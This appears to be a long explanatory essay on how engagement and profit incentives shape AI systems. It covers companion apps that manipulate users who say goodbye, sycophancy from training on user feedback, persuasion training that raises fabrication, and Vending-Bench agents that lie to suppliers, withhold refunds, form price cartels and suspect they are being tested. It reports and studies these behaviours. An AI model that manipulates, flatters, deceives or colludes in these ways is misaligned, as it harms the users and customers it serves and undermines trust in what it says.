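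Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell phrases. These phrases appeared in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an early chatbot site, and in about 12% of those in the other two sets. In the longest conversations, the share rose above half. A goodbye therefore tends to come from the most engaged users, just as they are about to stop bringing in money. The app can easily recognise a goodbye and send one more message before the user closes it.

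### What six apps replied

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers independently sorted the companions' replies into six types of manipulation:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving hurts the companion
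- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, or refusing permission to leave

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Excluding every reply that suggested the user was leaving too soon, about a quarter of the farewells on those five apps still drew a manipulative reply. That suggestion was the most common type, but a human friend might also make it, and some readers will think it too mild to count.

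The results do not clearly match how the apps earn money, since the three that carried ads had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five. Flourish, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without discouraging them, was the only app that sold no premium extras at the time. But it is also a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, so the audit cannot show which of these differences mattered.

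### How long people stayed

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using it. The table shows results from both experiments.

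| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

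All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The paper describes an increase in engagement of up to 14-fold, which is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds, a small imposition on one person, though it adds up for an app with millions of users.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 of the continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

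In the inequality from the first section, m > dV + qF, begging and threats raise the extra revenue m a little, but they also raise d, the chance that the user leaves. The curiosity message kept people longest without significantly increasing their wish to quit or warn others, or their belief that the company should be liable. An operator that tested many replies and dropped the ones that annoyed people would probably end up with a similar message.

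Users have some defence, since people become less curious when they perceive manipulative intent, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, an announcement of a talk by De Freitas in August 2026. The ratings in the last column are also only a rough guide to d, because they come from people imagining an app after reading one exchange, and nobody tracked whether users of real apps cancelled.

### Arguments that use up free messages

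Fifteen minutes with Jessie is very different from a relationship of a year or two. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI companion when they were about 18 to 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Ten had used companion apps such as Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI, and six had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

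Chen and Hiniker sort their findings into three groups. The first is manufactured intimacy, in which the chatbot escalated the relationship, agreed with everything or insisted it was real. The second is co-dependency. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she truly loved him, and would not accept her answer. Companions also ended nearly every message with another question. In the third group, the chatbot ignored limits the user had set, for example by returning to sexual content after being told to stop. One companion threatened suicide when its user tried to break up with it.

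The clearest link to payment comes from a woman whose app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When she and her AI boyfriend argued, he would block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay to continue making up. While another participant was visiting her real boyfriend, her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with someone else.

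Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that companies design companions to retain users. Their evidence shows what the chatbots wrote, but much less about why they wrote it. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character, based on a mentally ill character from a book. The study also had only 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, so it cannot show how common such behavior is.

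### Written in or trained in

De Freitas and colleagues do not know where the manipulative farewells came from either. A designer may have written them in, for instance by telling the companion in its system prompt to be sad when the user leaves. Somebody certainly decided on the message limits and notifications, but training can produce clinging or flattering replies that nobody asked for. This can happen in four steps.

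1. The company chooses a signal that it can collect automatically, such as a thumbs-up, another message from the user or a return visit the next day.
2. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies will get that signal.
3. The chatbot drafts several replies and the reward model scores them. The company either sends users the highest-scoring draft or adjusts the chatbot so that it writes more replies of that kind.
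4. The company tries the new version on some of its users, and releases it to everyone if the numbers go up.

A company can remove an instruction by deleting a line from the prompt, but a trained habit can return with the next round of training unless the company changes what it measures. With a trained habit, the company can also truthfully say that it never intended the result. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that foreseeability is a better test of blame than intent, since attachment is a predictable result of optimising for warmth and continued use.

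In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Chai's developers (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards, and counted the last replies before the user left as failures. The app then generated several drafts of each reply and sent the one that scored best. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. This scoring favors a hook that gets one more message over a graceful goodbye. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps in the 2025 audit. Its methods may have changed by then, or the scoring may have affected farewells less than one would expect.

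At Meta, similar training had almost the opposite effect on goodbyes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis, which users often give at the end of a pleasant conversation. In a live test, the most heavily trained version got 28% more hearts. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes said goodbye to people who were not leaving. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Meta's signal rewarded the endings that Chai's had penalised, so the choice of signal can matter more than the decision to train on users' behaviour.

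Averages can also hide who is affected. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users gave high ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some tests but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real products, but it shows that a company could check thousands of ordinary conversations and miss it.

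### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a companion app, but this is the best-documented case of the four steps above.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For the sycophantic update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

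OpenAI then tested several versions on a small share of users. One version, called HH internally, did best, and its users were more likely to come back the next day, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It went with the test results and finished releasing HH on 25 April. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

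OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and neither account suggests that anyone at the company asked for it. The ratings made flattery more likely during training, and the user tests then favoured a flattering version.

The rollback did not solve the whole problem, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases do not show how often the chatbot caused the crisis, since some of these people might have had one anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

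GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less, and outside experts found it safer, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and shared a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had fixed much of the behaviour, but the commercial pressure behind it remained.

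Later research suggests that other companies face this pressure too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on any of these reactions will tend to make them more sycophantic.

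Romance may also keep users talking. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This is only a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may both write more and express more romantic interest. But a reward model learns from correlations, so one trained to predict long conversations could still score romantic replies highly.

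### What users get from companions

Many people value their companions. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that companions can reduce loneliness. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man, said that talking to his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Another felt lonely on a trip until her companion recommended a nearby restaurant and said he had once eaten there with colleagues. This helped even though she knew he had made up the visit.

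Defenders of subscriptions can argue that they reward companies for satisfying customers, because a customer who feels harassed will cancel. OpenAI makes a similar argument about return visits. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The farewell experiments partly support the claim that harassed customers cancel, since begging and threats raised people's wish to quit by 24 to 28 points.

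But people also renew because they find it hard to leave. The man who was happy with his $40 had tried to give up Kindroid, and went back because its moving, talking characters seemed so alive. He counts as a satisfied customer in the company's figures, and he may be one, but the figures would be the same if he wished he could stop. Companion apps also lose many users over time, as De Freitas and colleagues note, which lowers V and gives operators less reason to keep users satisfied.

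Evidence on longer-term effects is mixed. In a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used it more. Chen and Hiniker cite a trial in which companions took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. That trial was randomised, which avoids this problem.

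### Laws, inquiries and lawsuits

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts chatbots used only for certain tasks, as Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243*. Operators must tell users they are talking to software and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content. If they know a user is a minor, they must also limit sexually explicit material, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). TechInformed adds that people injured by a violation can sue, and that a chatbot must remind children every three hours that it is not human.

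ArcaMax reported that some child-safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243 because they thought its exemptions favoured the industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and extends the regular reminders to adults.

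These state laws deal mainly with crises and with people who mistake software for a person, and do not regulate how a companion responds to an ordinary goodbye. Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would bar companion services from obstructing users who want to leave and require the services to stop when asked. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells also fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The general ban on dark patterns planned for the European Union's Digital Fairness Act may also cover them.

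In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companions for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders to gather information and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

Lawsuits put more direct pressure on operators. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he took his own life. Such cases raise the expected penalty, qF, for the gravest harms. They do little to deter the "one more thing" message, because nobody will sue over 82 seconds and California's right to sue requires an injury.

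There is little evidence yet on whether the state laws have changed how companions behave. De Freitas and colleagues did their audit before either law took effect, and Chen and Hiniker did not compare chats from before and after. Their interviews give some reason to doubt that reminders will weaken attachment. One man sent his companion photos of the terrible staff meals at his job, and she replied that she wished she could cook for him. He told the researchers he was deeply moved, even though he knew she was virtual.

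## Language models trained to win customers, votes and clicks

Chai, Meta and OpenAI trained chatbots on signals from people who were already using them. A company can also train a model to win over strangers, such as shoppers comparing two products. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated competitions for sales, votes and likes to test whether such training makes models less truthful. It did in most cases, but the effects were smaller and less consistent than the abstract suggests. The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value.

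### How the models learned to win

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted them to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

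Training had four steps.

1. The model read a source text and wrote two competing messages, reasoning privately before each one.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who read both messages, commented on them and picked one. Their short biographies came from an existing dataset, and one of them was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The message that most of the audience preferred won.
4. El and Zou trained the model on the result, using one of two methods.

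The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the losing message and makes the winner more likely in future, along with the reasoning that led to it. Training tries to lower this number, called the loss:

loss = −log P(winning message | source text)

P is the probability that the model gives to the message, so the loss falls as that probability rises. The other method, text feedback, adds the audience's comments:

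loss = −log P(winning message | source text) − sum of log P(comment | source text, both messages)

The sum covers all 20 comments, so to lower this loss, the model also has to predict what each audience member will say, for example that one pitch sounds vague. Unlike a win alone, a comment can show which part of a message worked.

Neither formula has a term for accuracy. Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, which almost any company could afford.

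### How GPT-4o looked for harm

GPT-4o compared each message with its source and answered a yes-or-no question about each type of harm. For sales pitches, it judged whether the text supported conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. For campaign statements and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic missing from the source. That definition includes invented death tolls, but also true figures that the model had learned elsewhere, and it excludes false claims without numbers. GPT-4o also checked campaign statements for populist phrases such as "take back", and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

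El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human judgements on 20 examples per question. The answers mostly matched the human judgements, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten posts that people thought encouraged dangerous acts. Half the examples in each set were harmful, so this comparison is a poor guide to what share of GPT-4o's flags are false alarms when it flags only one or two messages in a hundred.

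### Gains and harms in the results

The win rates below show how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training. A rate of 50% would mean training made no difference. The last column covers misrepresentation in the sales task and unsupported numbers in the other two.

| Task | Model and method | Win rate | Flagged messages, before and after |
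|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57%) |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% (+6%) |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22%) |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) |
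| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% (+139%) |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% (−15%) |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

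In their abstract, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that a trained model won 56.3% of its comparisons, and no actual sales took place. The two figures also come from different training methods. Llama gained 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came with text feedback.

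The election figures also come from different models and training methods. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method. The abstract that El and Zou published with the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning combines the figures in the same way.

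The mismatch exaggerates the trade-off more in sales than in elections. In elections, Llama's own 4.9-point gain came with a slightly larger rise in disinformation (26.2%) and a smaller rise in populism (8.5%). The sales result is also weak, because a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three extra pitches in 1,024, and GPT-4o's figure for the untrained model varied from 1.76% to 2.54% across three runs. Misrepresentation rose more in Qwen's pitches, but they hardly became more popular.

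The 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell while its posts became more popular, so a model can learn to write more popular posts without inventing more numbers. Even after the increase, Qwen invented numbers less often than Llama did before or after training. An operator worried about false posts would have had as much reason to consider which model to use as how to train it.

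The election results are the most consistent, since invented numbers rose by 22% to 27% for both models under both methods. Populist language also rose, from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's statements and from 23.0% to between 24% and 25% of Llama's. Encouragement of dangerous acts also increased but stayed below 2% of posts.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19%, but the rate of invented election numbers did not change on average and dangerous encouragement fell slightly. This audience produced the clearest sales result, in which Llama trained with text feedback won 57.1% of comparisons and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%.

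### Whether real people preferred the trained model

El and Zou also showed people 49 pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before it was trained with text feedback and one written after. They asked which description would make the reader more likely to buy. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

The statistical test treated those choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people judging the same few dozen products, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. It still suggests that training Llama to please GPT-4o-mini also made its pitches more persuasive to people. It doesn't show that false claims were the reason, because GPT-4o flagged them in very few of Llama's pitches.

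### Why telling the model to be truthful was not enough

One of the products was a Garmin watch case. Before training, the model's pitch did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone. Amazon's description did not mention silicone.

The simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches, not the product description, so they couldn't tell an invented detail from a true one, and the invented detail made the product easier to picture. If they chose the pitch that mentioned silicone, training made similar pitches more likely. The prompt still told the model to be faithful, but training didn't reward it for doing so, and each winning pitch that broke the instruction became an example of how to respond to that prompt.

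Majority voting can magnify a small preference for invented details. Suppose each of 20 shoppers independently has a 60% chance of choosing the pitch with the invented detail. If a coin toss settles ties, that pitch wins about 81% of the time.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured which tactics a reward for persuasion favours. Their models played prosecutors trying to convince a simulated juror in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. In 8,800 conversations, after adjusting for the strength of the case and the prompt, misrepresentation, false information and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the tactics most strongly associated with a conviction. Logical argument was also associated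 with success. The reward is the same whichever of these tactics works, so the model may learn whichever is easiest to find.

People often cannot tell accurate arguments from misleading ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially shift belief in either direction, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it.

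### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated shoppers in El and Zou's study never receive the product, so they cannot return a leather case that the seller had called silicone, write a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. No regulator fines the seller either. The training signal therefore includes only m, the extra revenue, from the first section's inequality, m > dV + qF. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

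Losses from returns and lawsuits influence a model only if they become part of its training signal. A company can suffer these losses and still train its model on clicks, because clicks are plentiful and arrive immediately. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for Facebook ads. The researchers first trained a reward model on pairs of ads that differed only in their text, marking the one with more clicks per view as better. AdLlama then learned to write text that the reward model scored highly, with penalties for length and for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward has no term for whether an ad is true. The researchers would have preferred to reward purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, and complaints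 about false claims are presumably even rarer.

In a ten-week test with about 35,000 American advertisers, AdLlama's users got 6.7% more clicks per view than users of a model trained to imitate good ads. Unlike the simulation, Facebook's tool lets an advertiser edit or reject each suggestion. The advertiser usually knows what the product is made of and can catch false claims, but will do so only if they care about accuracy.

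The best evidence from real audiences concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and a check of 466,769 claims made by the models. One method used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 percentage points to 9. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, possibly because the most persuasive models made more factual claims and so had more chances to be wrong.

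### Later experiments on learning from success

In the Old Bailey experiment, Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for how far it raised the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. With a juror who started at 10%, two Qwen models learned to raise that belief by 86 percentage points, up from 49 and 37 before training. They also went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. This effect is much stronger than the one El and Zou found, perhaps because the reward measured the size of each success and the model had three turns to argue with a stubborn juror. Fabrication also increased when the trained models played a nutritionist advising a patient or a seller persuading someone to view a house.

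Some of these fabrications were probably not deliberate. Wei and colleagues took false claims from the trials and asked the models whether the claims were true. The models accepted the same claims more often as training progressed.

A model can also learn from success without changing its parameters. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts from a client who could not see their real abilities. After a contest, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When GPT-5 agents received no guidance about honesty, their win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of their turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. Agents guided towards honesty could also win often, but their strategies transferred less well to new contracts. Because the unguided agents were already deceiving the client in most contests, the experiment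 shows existing deception becoming more frequent and does not show honest agents becoming dishonest. It also did not model long-term reputation.

In one experiment, training a model on conversations that ended in the company's favour did not clearly increase its lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which customer-service agents have a private incentive to deny customers something they are owed, such as a refund. The researchers first confirm that the model knows what the customer is owed, so that they do not count ignorance as lying. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of these conversations before the training and 52% after it. Training on conversations in which customers got what they were owed cut the rate to 40%.

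The training was small-scale, and only 10% of the original conversations had ended in the company's favour, which left few examples to learn from. Customers could also look up the company's policy, which made lying a less reliable way to win, but this protects only customers who check. Sceptical simulated customers caught 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, while trusting ones caught 32%.

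### Paying for honesty during training

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies. Telling the model which tactics were unacceptable and training it on honest examples both helped at first, but the effect faded once the model began learning from its wins. The model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, then used it anyway. Models trained to recognise fabrications did so with nearly perfect accuracy, but they used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

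Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from it for each type of unacceptable tactic that another model detected, enough to cancel out a 30-point gain in the juror's belief. This cut these tactics by more than half, and by 60% to 72% when the model first learned from honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini. Coercion fell more than distortion. The same model detected the tactics during training and in the final test, so part of the improvement may come from learning which tactics that model misses.

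*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) proposes a similar balance for news headlines, with one model steering the text towards engagement and another away from exaggeration. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training, but warn that no set of checks will catch every kind.

The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. Training with the penalty but without the honest examples increased their effect on the juror by only 26% to 27%, compared with about 75% and 130% when they were trained only to persuade. A seller who adds such a penalty may therefore lose customers to one who does not, unless the other seller also loses something by making false claims.

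Model providers can refuse some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company blocked the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A campaign could still train an open model on its own hardware, as El and Zou did.

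## Agents that run shops and set prices for profit

Besides writing sales pitches, an agent that runs a shop chooses the stock, haggles with suppliers, sets prices and decides whether unhappy customers get refunds. Its operator keeps the profit, and so gains from every extra dollar that customers pay and every dollar that suppliers fail to collect. The agent can earn that money by running a better shop, but it can also cheat, or join its rivals in keeping prices high so that none of them has to compete.

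### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs simulated businesses in which profit is the agent's only goal. The first, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), tested whether models could stay on task for a long time. The best models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

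The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco that costs $2 a day. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A run lasts one simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

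The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year. The instructions name the agent Charles Paxton and tell it that its primary goal is to maximise profits and its balance, and that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. In some runs, Andon Labs has also told agents to do "whatever it takes". Critics say this wording makes misconduct hard to interpret, because a model may treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed, as in poker. But many operators will also want profit from real agents, and most people would expect an employee given the same instructions not to defraud anyone.

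In Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the scores and behavior of the leading models in September 2026. The balances below are from solo runs and the cartels are from the Arena.

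| Model | Average balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, took part in no cartels |

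The most profitable model was also the honest one, so a model does not need to lie to score well. It is harder to tell whether misconduct increases a given model's profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, but giving up cartels cannot explain its lower solo score, because the solo version of the benchmark has no rival machines to collude with.

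Some models also suspect that they are in a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and customer complaints were test questions, and it ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it would treat real customers, as is bad behaviour by a model that believes no one can get hurt.

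### Lies, refused refunds and price cartels

Suppliers were the most common target of lies. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a second supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The second supplier matched the $1.00. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

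Customers lost money when agents withheld their refunds. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6, which held the record at the time with $8,018, told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not. Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests. A machine that sells to passers-by loses little future business when it loses a customer, so V in the inequality m > dV + qF is close to zero. The simulation has no small-claims court, and no card company to reverse the payment, so qF is zero too.

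Agents both formed cartels with rivals and broke them. The best-known episode, described in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), comes from Arena games in July 2026 between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report it. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. The management answered every message with a stock reply and never intervened.

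A made-up example shows why such deals break down. Suppose that 90 people a day buy a drink and the three machines share them equally. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 drinks and makes $19.50. A machine that drops to $2.14 takes all 90 customers and makes $57.60 that day. If its rivals then match the new price, it makes $19.20 a day from then on, so breaking the deal pays off. But if they drop to $1.55 and stay there, each machine makes $1.50 a day, and the cheater has lost its $38.10 gain by the third day at that price. A cartel therefore lasts only if its members expect to lose more from the punishment for a price cut than they gain from the cut.

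Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements in these games, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also dealt with its rivals far more often than Opus 4.8 did, which may explain part of the difference. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Neighbouring versions of one company's model can therefore behave in opposite ways, so upgrading an agent may unintentionally change how it treats competitors.

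### Shops with real customers

People have usually taken advantage of agents that run real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to make a profit, but its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and passed up $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. In a later trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, covered by Futurism, reporters talked the agent into giving away stock and buying a PlayStation, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

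A second phase of Project Vend went better, but IntuitionLabs points out that the shop got a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so we can't credit the improvement to any one of them.

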